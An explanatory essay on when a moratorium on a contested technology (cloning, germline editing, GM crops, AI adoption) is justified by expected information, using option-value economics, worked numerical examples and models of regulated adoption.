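# When a moratorium on a contested technology is justified by expected information, and when it is only delay

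## What is a moratorium, and what decision does it put off?

A moratorium on a technology, or a pause in everyday language, is a temporary stop to its research, development or use that leaves the final decision open. The term comes from the Latin *mora*, meaning delay, and was used in debt law before it was applied to technology. Merriam-Webster's entry for *moratorium* still lists the authorized postponement of a payment first. Just as a debtor must still repay the money after a moratorium, a government that declares one on a technology must still decide what to do about it.

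Scientists, campaigners and legislators have asked for such stops on human cloning, heritable changes to human DNA, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, and an open letter of March 2023 asked for one on the training of the most powerful AI systems. Very often they argue that people know too little to decide now, but will know more later and make a better decision then. The molecular biologist Elizabeth Blackburn opposed a pause on cloning research, but she described the goal fairly in a statement appended to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002): "wait until something happens, then make a decision". Such a pause is justified if the information is coming and waiting for it does less harm than a wrong decision would. If no information is coming, the pause is only delay unless there is some other reason for it.

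### Bans, speed limits, conditional approvals and silence

The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President George W. Bush, recommended a ban and a moratorium in the same proposal on human cloning. The cloning it considered means moving the nucleus of an adult cell into an egg without a nucleus, so that the egg starts to grow as an embryo. A doctor might then transfer the embryo to a womb to produce a child, or a researcher might take it apart for its stem cells. All seventeen members who stated a position wanted to ban the first use permanently. A majority of ten recommended a four-year moratorium on the second.

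The day after such a law took effect, scientists would have been barred from both cloning children and research cloning, but the reasons for the two restrictions differed. A ban is meant to last, and its supporters argue for it on the merits. The council held that cloning children would probably do serious harm and injustice to the children, the women involved and society, and it was not waiting for any result that might change its mind. It worried that a "mere moratorium" on this use would waste the best chance of a permanent law. On research cloning, by contrast, the majority argued that the country was too divided and the evidence too limited for a final answer either way.

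The seven-member minority preferred conditional approval, under which a technology goes ahead now on set terms. They wanted an authority to license and review every project, track each cloned embryo and forbid anyone to grow one beyond a limit, for which they suggested fourteen days. In practice, conditional approval can be close to a moratorium. Some of the members who favoured permission would have withheld it until strict rules and a means of enforcing them existed, and until then laboratories would have been as idle as under the majority's plan. But under conditional approval the authorities have already decided that the technology is acceptable in principle.

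A speed limit is a cap on how fast a technology may advance or spread in a given period. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that pushes a technology to some level, of development or of deployment, and can never lower it. The regulator sets a cap, *c*(*t*), for each period *t*. The firm faces no penalty below the cap and an infinite penalty above it. The regulator adjusts the cap to the evidence, so *c*(*t*+1) may exceed *c*(*t*) by a lot, a little or nothing. Under a moratorium the increase is zero for a while, and under a ban it stays zero. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a well-chosen adaptive cap gives society the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what the firm is learning or how far its interests differ from everyone else's. The proof does not show that the increase should be zero, so anyone who wants a full stop has to explain why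 a slow advance would not be enough.

A de facto moratorium is a stop that no law announces, and it happens when authorities do not take the decisions in front of them. The standard example is the European Union's treatment of genetically modified crops, which the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged at the World Trade Organization. *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the record of the dispute kept by the American trade office, USTR, reports that the panel ruled in 2006. It found that the European side had applied a general moratorium on approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, which the Europeans had "categorically denied". According to the summary of the ruling on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, five member states, the European Commission or both had held up approvals through what they did or failed to do. The panel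 classed this as a procedural decision to delay the substantive decisions on approval.

### What stops, and what goes on teaching

A moratorium can pause research, development or use, and the choice determines which source of knowledge it cuts off. Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish two sources: learning by doing, which requires people to develop the technology further or use it, and learning by waiting, which happens over time while the technology stays where it is. Doing risks scaling up something dangerous that nobody can then scale back, while waiting postpones any benefits. The two also interact, since a side effect may show only after a technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has then passed, in which case neither halting the technology before any use nor rushing to expand it will reveal the effect.

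The proposals for human genome editing show that a moratorium can stop one use of a technology while research on it continues. In March 2019 Eric Lander, Françoise Baylis, Emmanuelle Charpentier and other researchers and bioethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on changes to sperm, eggs or embryos that children would inherit. According to The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, the call covered the creation of gene-edited children but not laboratory research. David Baltimore and colleagues had made much the same distinction in 2015 when, according to *Trust in Science*, they wanted to "strongly discourage" clinical attempts while encouraging open research into how well and how precisely the editing tool CRISPR–Cas9 works. A moratorium like this gives up what researchers could learn from edited children, but hardly anyone now thinks that knowledge would justify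 creating them, and researchers can still learn from laboratory work.

The council's four-year moratorium applied one step earlier, to the laboratory research itself. The majority expected evidence to come instead from animal cloning and from adult stem cells, which might make cloned embryos unnecessary. Blackburn replied that nobody can learn about oranges by studying only apples, and that only the halted research could supply the missing facts. Her objection would have had little force against the 2019 proposal, which was also called a moratorium but did not halt laboratory research.

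A moratorium can also cover only some uses of a technology. Daniel Therrien, then Canada's privacy commissioner, told a parliamentary committee that a ban or moratorium would more likely make sense for particular uses of facial recognition than for the technology as a whole, because some police uses might serve the public (openparliament.ca, 2019). Although Therrien did not mention it, a narrow pause also lets people keep gaining experience from the uses still allowed.

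### Three ways for a pause to end

The exit condition of a pause is whatever must happen for it to end: a date, a finding, a safeguard or a vote. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, observe that moratoria usually have either a fixed term, often with a clause for extension, or a triggering event. They define a moratorium as the temporary suspension of an otherwise permitted activity, and conclude that a permanent or open-ended one "cannot hold". That seems right as a definition, but in practice there is a third kind of ending, where the pause continues until somebody with authority makes a new decision.

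A date is the easiest exit condition to write and to check, but four years can pass without one useful result. A great deal therefore depends on the default at expiry, meaning what happens if the end date comes with the question still unanswered. The council's majority said explicitly that the moratorium should lapse if Congress did nothing after four years. Inaction would have favoured the researchers, because legislators who still objected would have had to win a second vote.

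A condition ties the pause to an event instead of a date, which suits the argument from information better. It also takes more work to propose because, as Kaan and colleagues note, whoever proposes a trigger has to justify it and show how it serves the moratorium's purpose. A condition that no one could ever meet, or recognise as met, turns the pause into a ban, so any serious review of a pause has to check for this.

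The 2019 germline proposal combined the two. It began with a fixed period in which no country would allow any clinical use. *New call to ban gene edited babies divides biologists* (2019) quotes the proposal's suggestion that "five years might be appropriate". During that time an international framework would be set up, perhaps with a coordinating body under the World Health Organization. Under the text of the call carried by UNAM Global, nations would then be free to make their own decisions, but they are asked to commit voluntarily to approving no clinical use "unless certain conditions are met". If nothing further is decided, the stop therefore remains in place. The four-year and five-year proposals thus had opposite defaults, and for a researcher planning a career that difference probably matters more than the extra year.

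The European crop moratorium had no end date and no declared condition for ending. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision to give no more approvals until the member states could agree on a stricter system and put it in place. That was an exit condition of a sort, but because the European side denied that any moratorium existed, applicants could not hold the authorities to it. Blackburn feared a similar outcome in the United States, where the oversight rules that some people wanted to wait for "might well never emerge". Opponents of the research would then have used administrative delay to get the ban they had failed to win in the legislature.

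### Acting early, on little knowledge

The Collingridge dilemma underlies these disputes. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs it from two requirements. To avoid harm from a technology, people must know that the harm is coming, and they must still be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but do not know what to change. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive, because other technologies and habits have developed around it and would have to change too. In Collingridge's example, people could easily have changed the car's design and use in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol.

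A moratorium resolves the dilemma only if people can learn about a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. A pause may give them no way to do this. It is hard to see what a ten-year halt to car sales in 1908 would have taught anyone about the air in a city full of commuters. When a moratorium can't supply the missing knowledge, the decision at its end is no better informed than one made at the start.

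Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was doomed, and recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, including his advice to keep several technical options open to avoid relying on any one of them. On this view, a small, reversible start may be better than a pause. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate early on how much of it is worth paying for because, as Collingridge argued, a technology's consequences are then hard to predict. He adds that knowledge comes by degrees, since the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. For judging a proposed moratorium, then, the technology's stage of development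 is a weaker guide than how closely it resembles things people already understand. *Social Control of Technological Risks* partly supports this. It finds that societies have managed risks better where they knew the causal mechanism, even for novel technologies, and worse where capabilities were diffuse and poorly defined or where the danger depended on how people would respond.

The precautionary principle, which people also invoke in debates over moratoriums, is a rule about acting before there is proof. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. (A step is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be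 nearly as bad as the harm itself.) The principle is directed against delay in protecting the environment, and a moratorium may well be one of the protective measures it supports. But it does not settle how long such a measure should last, or require anyone to name an awaited finding, meaning the particular result or development that could change the decision. A government could therefore use the same wording of Principle 15 to justify a pause on its first day and in its twentieth year.

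### Two complaints, and some defences that need no new facts

Arguments over moratoria mostly involve two complaints. One is that going ahead is reckless, because people would be taking an irreversible step without knowing what it will do. The council's majority defended its moratorium this way, warning that after the first cloned embryo "there will be no turning back". The other complaint is that asking for more information is a way of never deciding. Janet Rowley, a physician and scientist in the council's minority, predicted that four more years without research would simply "maintain our ignorance". The US Trade Representative made a similar charge against Europe in the crop dispute, arguing that the EU's own scientific committees had recognised many of the products as safe, and that the approval system was not operating at all, rather than being slow or careful. The panel found undue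 delay for 24 of the 27 products that the complainants had listed.

The strength of each complaint depends on the technology. The first is strong when the step is irreversible and useful knowledge is near, because keeping the choice open then has value, which economists call option value. If the knowledge will not come, or would come only from the activity that has stopped, the second complaint is strong. These are questions of fact, and people who agree on the facts may disagree less than they expected. The President's Council on Bioethics tried to be fair to both sides with two rules. It said that whoever has the power to decide needs to be persuaded that it is time to proceed, but should not prevent the step out of "some vague fear" of harms of unknown size.

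Some defences of a pause do not depend on learning anything. One, which Koh and Sanguanmoo treat separately from the rest of their argument, is that a pause gives people time to build safeguards. In their model, a harmful technology has some chance of becoming safe in each period, and that chance stays the same or shrinks as the technology grows. A second defence is bargaining. The council's majority thought that without a moratorium, few supporters of cloning research would have much incentive to help create an effective regulatory system, so the moratorium was partly a way to get them to negotiate.

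The third is moral objection, which can easily be presented as a request for time, as the council's votes show. On research cloning alone, seven members wanted to permit it, seven wanted to ban it, and only three chose a moratorium. Yet ten voted for the moratorium. The legal philosopher Robert George, one of the ten, wrote that the best policy would permanently ban all cloning, because he held that an embryo deserves the same moral respect as any other human being. The theologian Gilbert Meilaender supported the moratorium because it prohibited all human cloning for four years and left time to strengthen the case against it. He specifically rejected using that time to draw up rules for allowing the research. Neither man was being deceptive, since both published their reasons. But those reasons depend on a view about the status of embryos, and no result from an animal laboratory could have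 given George cause to change his vote. Someone who supports a pause on such grounds has to win the moral argument, and cannot rely on the arguments of colleagues whose decision depends on what happens during the pause.

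## When is it worth paying to wait?

Economists first worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. When a government is deciding whether to clear a forest for farming, standard cost-benefit analysis averages the possible results of clearing and of keeping it, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the higher average. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that this method goes wrong when clearing is irreversible and people will learn more later, because a government that keeps the forest can still clear it next year. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, made the same point about a highway around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to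 risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, names three conditions that must all hold for waiting to have this extra value: the outcome is uncertain, the step is irreversible, and people will learn something relevant before the later decision. If the step were reversible, they could take it now and undo it if the news was bad. If they cannot resolve their ignorance, the chapter says, "there is nothing to be gained by delay". It is usually easy to show that a new technology's effects are uncertain, and often that some of them are irreversible, so most arguments for a moratorium depend on the third condition. The basic models simply assume that information arrives as time passes, whatever anyone decides, which is a large assumption for a technology that people learn about by using it.

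### A worked example

Suppose a technology is safe with probability 0.8, in which case using it is worth 100. With probability 0.2 it is dangerous, and using it causes an irreversible loss of 200. Never using it is worth 0. Waiting one period shrinks all later gains and losses by a tenth.

Using the technology now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. This is positive, so it would pass a standard analysis. But if a one-period pause is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe, people will then use it only if it is, so the pause is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0) = 72. If the pause reveals nothing, they face the same gamble one period later, which is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36.

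To put the rule in symbols, let *v* be the unknown value of using the technology, *s* whatever people learn during the pause, and *β* the factor by which waiting shrinks later values, here 0.9. E[ ] stands for an average weighted by probability, and E[*v* | *s*] for the average value of *v* once people know *s*. Then they should wait if

*β* × E[ max( E[*v* | *s*], 0 ) ] > E[*v*].

The right-hand side is the value of going ahead now. The left-hand side takes the better of going ahead and stopping for each piece of news people might hear, then averages the results. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the same order for an optimal decision. The standard analysis averages first and then makes one choice, so it leaves out the value of being able to respond to what people learn.

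Most pauses offer only some chance of an answer. If that chance is *q*, and the pause otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 72*q* + 36(1 − *q*), or 36 + 36*q*. That exceeds 40 only if *q* is greater than 1/9.

The one-in-nine threshold assumes that waiting reduces later values only slightly. If a period of waiting reduced them by a quarter, the chance of an answer would have to exceed one in three. If it halved them, even a pause that was certain to reveal the truth would be worth no more than acting now. When a pause ends without an answer, extending it is justified only if the next period also offers better than a one-in-nine chance of one. The lack of an answer so far should normally make the people deciding less hopeful about the next period.

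A pause is much easier to justify when the alternative is a permanent ban. In the example, the ban is worth 0, while even the uninformative pause is worth 36. The OECD chapter shows that, for its forest, waiting is always better than committing to preserve it forever, as long as some possible finding would make clearing it the right choice. Someone who would otherwise vote for a ban therefore needs much less evidence to prefer a pause than someone who would otherwise approve the technology.

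### Two quantities called option value

Economists use the term option value for two different quantities. The *quasi-option value*, which comes from Arrow, Fisher, Henry and the later work of Michael Hanemann, is the value of learning to someone who is going to wait anyway. In the example it is 72 − 36 = 36. In 1994, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the use of financial option theory to analyze investment. Their option value is the value of the best plan when people can wait and learn, minus the value of the best plan when they must act now or never. In the example it is 72 − 40 = 32. This is 4 less than the quasi-option value because it also subtracts the value lost by waiting, even if nobody learns anything.

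The Dixit–Pindyck figure is easier to use for deciding on a pause. If it is positive, waiting is better than acting now, and its size is the most anyone should pay for the chance to wait. A positive quasi-option value, however, does not show that a pause is worthwhile. If the chance of an answer is one in twenty, the quasi-option value is 1.8 but the delay costs 4, so people should go ahead. Traeger also describes the opposite mistake, which is to compare the 40 from acting now with a quasi-option value of 36. This seems to favour going ahead, but it omits the value of being able to act later at all, which is another 36 in this example, so the 40 should be compared with 72.

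The two measures of option value can also differ substantially in ordinary business cases. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget per period. A widget sells for 200 now, and from the next period its price will be either 100 or 300 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building at once is worth 600, and waiting to see the price is worth 773. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 173 and the quasi-option value is 227, so a report that doesn't specify which one it means by "the option value" could mislead readers by nearly a third.

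Few economists have estimated such values for real environmental decisions, and the results collected in the OECD chapter vary widely. Bulte and colleagues found in 2002 that uncertainty justified some extra conservation of tropical forests in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa, the price respondents put on losing a further year of learning was more than 75 percent of what they would pay for the improvement. The chapter also mentions Wesseler's 2000 suggestion that postponing genetically modified crops in Europe had a positive quasi-option value. This is weaker support for the European crop moratorium than it sounds, because a quasi-option value can never be negative. To justify the moratorium,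 it would have to be larger than the net benefit lost by waiting.

### Evidence that can change the decision

A pause usually gives researchers time for only an imperfect test, which misses some dangers and raises some false alarms. The value of such a test depends on how bad the news must be to change the decision. In the example, people initially put the chance of danger at one in five. They should refuse the technology if that chance rises above one in three, because the expected loss would then exceed the expected gain.

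Suppose there are two tests. The strong one catches 60 percent of dangers and raises a false alarm for 5 percent of safe technologies. The weak one catches 20 percent and raises a false alarm for 15 percent.

| | Strong test | Weak test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the test raises an alarm | 16% | 16% |
| Chance of danger after an alarm | 75% | 25% |
| Chance of danger after no alarm | about 10% | about 19% |
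| Right decision after an alarm | Refuse | Go ahead |
| Value of waiting for the test | 54 | 36 |

Both tests raise an alarm equally often, so the two research programmes might look equally productive to an outsider. After an alarm from the strong test, people should drop the technology, and waiting for the result is worth 54, compared with 40 from acting now. An alarm from the weak test raises the chance of danger only to one in four, which is still below one in three, so people would go ahead whatever the result. Waiting for it is therefore worth 36, the same as waiting with no test. The weak test does produce real information, which a scientist might well want to publish, but that information doesn't justify a pause.

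In this example, a test can change the decision only if its detection rate is more than twice its false-alarm rate. The delay is worthwhile only if the detection rate minus twice the false-alarm rate is more than one ninth.

These thresholds depend on how bad people think the danger is. If someone puts the loss at 400 instead of 200, acting now is worth exactly 0 to them. Waiting for the weak test is worth 3.6, because they would refuse the technology after an alarm and accept it otherwise. Two people can therefore agree completely about what a study is likely to find and still disagree about whether to wait for it, and both can be right by their own values.

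### Approving the technology and watching it

So far the loss has been irreversible. Suppose instead that harm shows early, and that people can then withdraw the technology at a loss of 20. Approving it and watching for harm is now worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76. That is better than the 72 from a pause that is certain to reveal whether the technology is safe, because people get the benefits without delay if it is safe and lose only a little if it is dangerous. Approving and watching remains better as long as the loss from withdrawal is less than 40.

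Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) find a similar pattern for firms in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*. The option to sell capacity later generally strengthens the incentive to invest now, and the option to expand later weakens it. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to correct rests on much the same reasoning.

All of this assumes that withdrawal works. If it might fail, leaving the full loss of 200, then approving and watching beats the perfect pause only if withdrawal succeeds more than eight times in nine. But few pauses are perfect, and when both methods are unreliable, the pause is better only if its chance of giving an answer exceeds the chance of a successful withdrawal by more than one-ninth. A medicines regulator can take a drug off the market and usually has a good idea of how quickly side effects will show, which favours approving and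 watching. Nobody can withdraw a heritable change from a child already born, so for germline editing the comparison favours a pause. Much of the practical argument about a moratorium should therefore be about how soon harm would show and whether anyone could act on it.

### Why only bad news gives waiting its value

Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the US Federal Reserve, used the same reasoning in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) to explain why businesses sometimes stop investing all at once. His rule is that a business should invest in an irreversible project now if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the next period will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake. In the worked example, the cost of delay is 4, the probability of a mistake is 0.2, and its size after a period's delay is 180. Since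 0.2 × 180 is 36, which is more than 4, it is right to wait for an answer that is certain.

The calculation of that 36 doesn't use the possible gain of 100. In the version of the paper published in 1983, Bernanke called this the "bad news principle": the value of waiting depends on how bad the bad news might be, and the size of the good news is irrelevant. Maoz (2004) explains why in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, by comparing investing now with waiting until good news arrives. Once it arrives, the investor collects the same profits under either plan, so the plans differ only in what happens before then, or if the good news never comes.

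If the safe technology were worth 150 instead of 100, an answer would still be worth 36, but the loss from delay would rise from 4 to 8, and a pause would be worthwhile only if the chance of an answer were better than two in nine. If instead the possible loss from the technology were 300 rather than 200, any chance better than one in 27 would be enough. So people who want to pause a technology they would otherwise approve cannot justify the pause by saying that its benefits may turn out larger than anyone expects. They need to name a possible finding that would make them regret having gone ahead.

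The principle needs a qualification when people would refuse the technology on present evidence. If the chance of danger were one half, acting now would be worth −50, so without further information it would be sensible to refuse. A pause that revealed the truth would be worth 45, all of it from the chance of discovering that the technology is safe. The value of possible good news should therefore be counted in full when the alternative to a pause is a ban.

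Bad news must also be reasonably likely. If the chance of danger in the example is below one in 21, even a pause that is certain to reveal the truth loses more than it gains. Bernanke shows the effect of changing probabilities using an energy-importing economy that faces a newly formed cartel of exporters. Investors can build energy-saving machines, which are the right choice if the cartel lasts, or energy-using ones, which are far more productive if it collapses. At first they expect it to collapse soon and build energy-using machines. As it survives they become unsure and may stop building altogether, even though either kind of machine would earn a positive return and idle resources earn nothing. Once the cartel has lasted long enough to convince them, they start building energy-saving machines. This pause is unannounced and has no set length, and it ends because each period brings evidence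 about whether the cartel will last. Bernanke adds that even great uncertainty is no reason to wait if it is unlikely to shrink soon.

In experiments reported in *Investment under Uncertainty*, students and professional traders made choices broadly consistent with the options model, which includes the principle. This suggests that people can follow the reasoning when the pay-offs are clear, but it doesn't make the principle the right rule for a legislature.

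### When better information favours less caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that for a single irreversible step, the more people expect to learn, the more careful they should be today. Once someone has taken the step, new information can't change the decision, so better information leaves the value of acting now unchanged and can only raise the value of waiting. If waiting was the best choice when people expected poor information, it remains the best choice when they expect better information.

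But many decisions are about how much to do, and for those the result can reverse. One of Epstein's examples follows the intuition. A planner who can pave any share of some farmland, but cannot unpave it, should pave less now if better information is coming. In another example, a person decides how much of their wealth to spend now, before they know what their later savings will earn. They cannot unspend money, which is a reason to save more while they wait for better information. But that information will also help them invest more wisely later, which gives them less reason to worry about the future and more freedom to spend now. Whether they should save more or less depends on their attitude to risk, and for logarithmic preferences, a common mathematical form, the prospect of information makes no difference.

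Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, ask the same question about pollution, with the precautionary principle in mind. In their model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic. The damage depends on how much they consume over two periods, minus what decays in between, and scientists learn something about the toxicity before the second period. Better science again has two opposing effects. People expect to be better off because they can adjust their later consumption to what scientists learn, which encourages them to consume more now. But they will also consume heavily after reassuring news, which exposes them to more risk, and a prudent person prepares for that by consuming less now.

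Which effect is stronger depends on two properties of the function *v*, which describes how much people value each level of consumption. Risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, measures how strongly a future risk makes them save. Gollier and colleagues find that better information favours less consumption now only if *P* is at least 2*A*. For a standard family of preferences, this means that the coefficient of relative risk aversion must not exceed 1. Econometric estimates of this coefficient run from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may or may not hold in practice.

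In the most informative case they simulated, the news moved the chance of severe damage from one half to either 0.7 or 0.3. With a coefficient of 0.5, the prospect of this news cut the best level of first-period consumption from 10 to 4, or to below 2 if people could not remove the pollutant faster than it decays naturally. With a coefficient of 2 and no such limit on removal, the prospect of the same news raised the best level of first-period consumption.

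Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that these exceptions matter less than they seem to, because the condition on prudence is sufficient but not necessary and caution may still be right where it fails. They consider the genuine exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, maintain that the economic argument for precaution is weak because other effects can offset the value of flexibility. The two sides disagree partly because they want to prove different things. The condition on prudence identifies preferences for which better information favours caution across a whole class of risks, while Narain and colleagues care about whether it does so in the cases people are likely to meet.

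Epstein's simple result applies to a proposal to completely stop a single irreversible step, such as the first release of something that will spread by itself. A speed limit of the kind Koh and Sanguanmoo describe is a decision about how much to use a technology, and expecting scientists to know more in five years does not by itself justify a tighter limit today. Someone proposing a tighter limit would also have to show that the extra use in the meantime does damage that people could not make up for by using less later.

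### Harm from waiting, and choices that disappear

The worked example treats waiting as a small, predictable loss, but waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter illustrates this with climate policy. Governments that spend heavily on cutting emissions cannot get the money back if warming proves mild, which is an argument for waiting. However, the gases keep accumulating while they wait, and they cannot undo the damage if warming proves severe. Both choices are partly irreversible, so the irreversibility of one is not enough to decide between them.

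If the pause causes an irreversible loss, even a pause certain to produce an answer is worthwhile only if that loss is below 32, the Dixit–Pindyck value given earlier. A loss of 14 would raise the required chance of an answer from one in nine to one in two. For a medical technology, the loss might be patients who die before a treatment arrives, and a defender of the pause has to count them the same way as the possible victims of going ahead.

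The calculation also assumes that the choice will still be available when the pause ends. Bernanke's model includes a final date, after which the project is unavailable or too expensive. Markets change, research teams break up, and a rival who does not pause may take the irreversible step for everyone. In the example, if the chance of losing the opportunity during the pause is more than four in nine, acting now is better than waiting, even if the pause is certain to reveal the truth.

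The same figure applies if the opportunity survives but the authorities never take it up. Suppose the stop continues unless the authorities lift it, and they might not lift it even after learning that the technology is safe. If the chance of that failure is more than four in nine, the perfect pause is again worth less than the 40 from acting now. Blackburn had this worry about cloning research, fearing that the awaited oversight rules might never emerge. What happens by default when a pause expires therefore affects its value as well as its fairness, because information is worth something only if the people who receive it are able and willing to act on it.

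## Does the information arrive if the technology stands still?

In the worked example, a pause brought some chance of an answer. Where that answer comes from matters a great deal in practice, though it made no difference to the arithmetic. People can learn by waiting, as when the side effects of past use slowly show, or by doing. They can also pay for laboratory work, computer models or small trials during a pause.

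A pause that stops learning by doing has to rely on time and paid research for new information. Waiting requires little, but unlike research, it can't be directed at a particular question. Research needs money, people and permission, and a broad enough moratorium forbids it too. Economic models usually treat the two as one because the technology's level stays the same in both cases, so they don't distinguish a pause in which researchers are working on the question from one in which nobody is.

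### Why a cap should move

The speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model applies to a firm that can raise a technology's level but never lower it. At the start, nobody knows whether the technology is good, so that society gains more at higher levels, or bad, so that it loses more. A firm that scales up to find out whether the technology is dangerous therefore cannot return to a safer level if it is.

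The firm may know more than the regulator, and it ignores part of the harm or keeps an outsized share of the gains. The regulator works out the path it would choose for the technology if it controlled the technology directly and had only public information, then sets the cap in each period at the level on that path.

Theorem 1 is the guarantee mentioned earlier, and no other rule, including any tax, can guarantee more. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can beat direct control by the regulator, so the result of direct control is the most that any rule could guarantee. The cap delivers at least that much whatever the firm knows. If the firm goes right up to the cap, society gets the path the regulator would have chosen under direct control. If the firm stops short, it must have seen bad news or think that bad news may be coming. Since the firm minds the harm less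 than society does, any worry big enough to hold it back also justifies holding back for society's sake.

A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never has reason to replace it, whatever has happened so far. Theorem 2 shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent rule that also has the best guarantee against both the firm's private knowledge and its preferences. A moratorium with a fixed term that nobody may shorten would generally not be time-consistent, because the regulator would want to end it if reassuring news came in the first year.

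The cap amounts to a full stop whenever the regulator prefers to hold the level constant for a while. That makes sense if the next step is risky and the regulator is likely to learn how risky by waiting. If waiting provides no information, a regulator who would not raise the level today will face the same choice with the same knowledge tomorrow, and will again not raise it. So without learning by waiting, research or new safeguards, a moratorium that was right on its first day stays right forever and is therefore a ban.

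These results depend on strong assumptions. The model has one firm and no foreign rival who could ignore the cap. The regulator can observe the level and enforce the limit perfectly, and the firm is never more cautious than society. Nobody can lower the level, although in reality people withdraw many technologies at some cost. The theorems also do not determine where the cap should be. To calculate it, the regulator must know how much people will learn by waiting and by doing, and the two sides of a dispute over a moratorium often disagree about exactly that.

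### Learning from quiet years or from use

Two models of AI adoption show how much depends on whether information arrives while the technology stands still. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) considers a technology that could spread to every sector but might turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. People start with a probability *μ* that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate *λ*, so while no disaster occurs, *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*).

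In their example, *μ* starts at 20 percent and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, *μ* falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent. The best policy is gradual adoption, beginning in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, since a more capable technology would also do more harm. With these numbers, their formula implies that no sector should adopt the technology for roughly the first 18 years, or 9 if it improves faster, which is effectively a moratorium. But the new technology in this example starts out no better than the old one, so delay sacrifices very little in the early years.

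For simplicity, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the number of sectors using a technology does not affect when its danger becomes apparent. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but concede that early adoption may be informative, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Their assumption is hardest to accept when the technology is at a complete standstill. Years without an accident are reassuring only if somebody could have noticed the danger, so 20 such years at a chemical plant that has never been switched on are no evidence that the plant is safe.

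Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption. There are two periods, and if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1. If no harm appears, the chance of danger falls from *μ* to

*μ*(1 − *x*) / [*μ*(1 − *x*) + 1 − *μ*].

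When nobody uses the technology, *x* is 0 and the belief does not move.

Suppose that in each period, full use brings either the gain of 100 or the loss of 200 from the earlier worked example, with the same shrinkage from waiting. If people cannot learn from using the technology, they should still refuse it when the chance of danger is above one in three. If they can learn from using it, and can withdraw it after the first period, they should use it fully as long as that chance is below about 49 percent. Between those two figures, they expect a loss in the first period, but what they learn is worth more than the loss.

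If people cannot withdraw the technology once they adopt it, a partial start is often best. When the chance of danger is 30 percent, people who would adopt the technology fully if they expected to learn nothing should instead start at about 59 percent of full scale. If no harm appears, their estimate of the danger falls to about 15 percent and they expand to full scale. When the chance is 35 percent, people who would refuse the technology if they expected to learn nothing should still start at about 46 percent. The prospect of learning gives neither group a reason to stop completely. A complete stop is right only when the danger is even more likely, and it remains right in the second period because nobody has learned anything in the meantime.

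Gans calls Acemoglu and Lensman's kind of learning "lab learning", and finds that it favours delay only when people can't reverse adoption. In that case, the prospect of laboratory results makes optimists more cautious but doesn't affect pessimists, who were not going to adopt the technology yet. If people can reverse adoption, they have no reason to hold back a technology that is worth using on present evidence, because they can withdraw it if laboratory research reveals a problem.

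Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans expects lab learning to work for products that behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. It works less well where the harm depends on how people respond. A short trial of generative AI in a school might find that it makes assessment harder and demotivates students, but miss the longer-term benefits of personalised teaching. Conversely, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a trial but change behaviour only after millions of people have used it.

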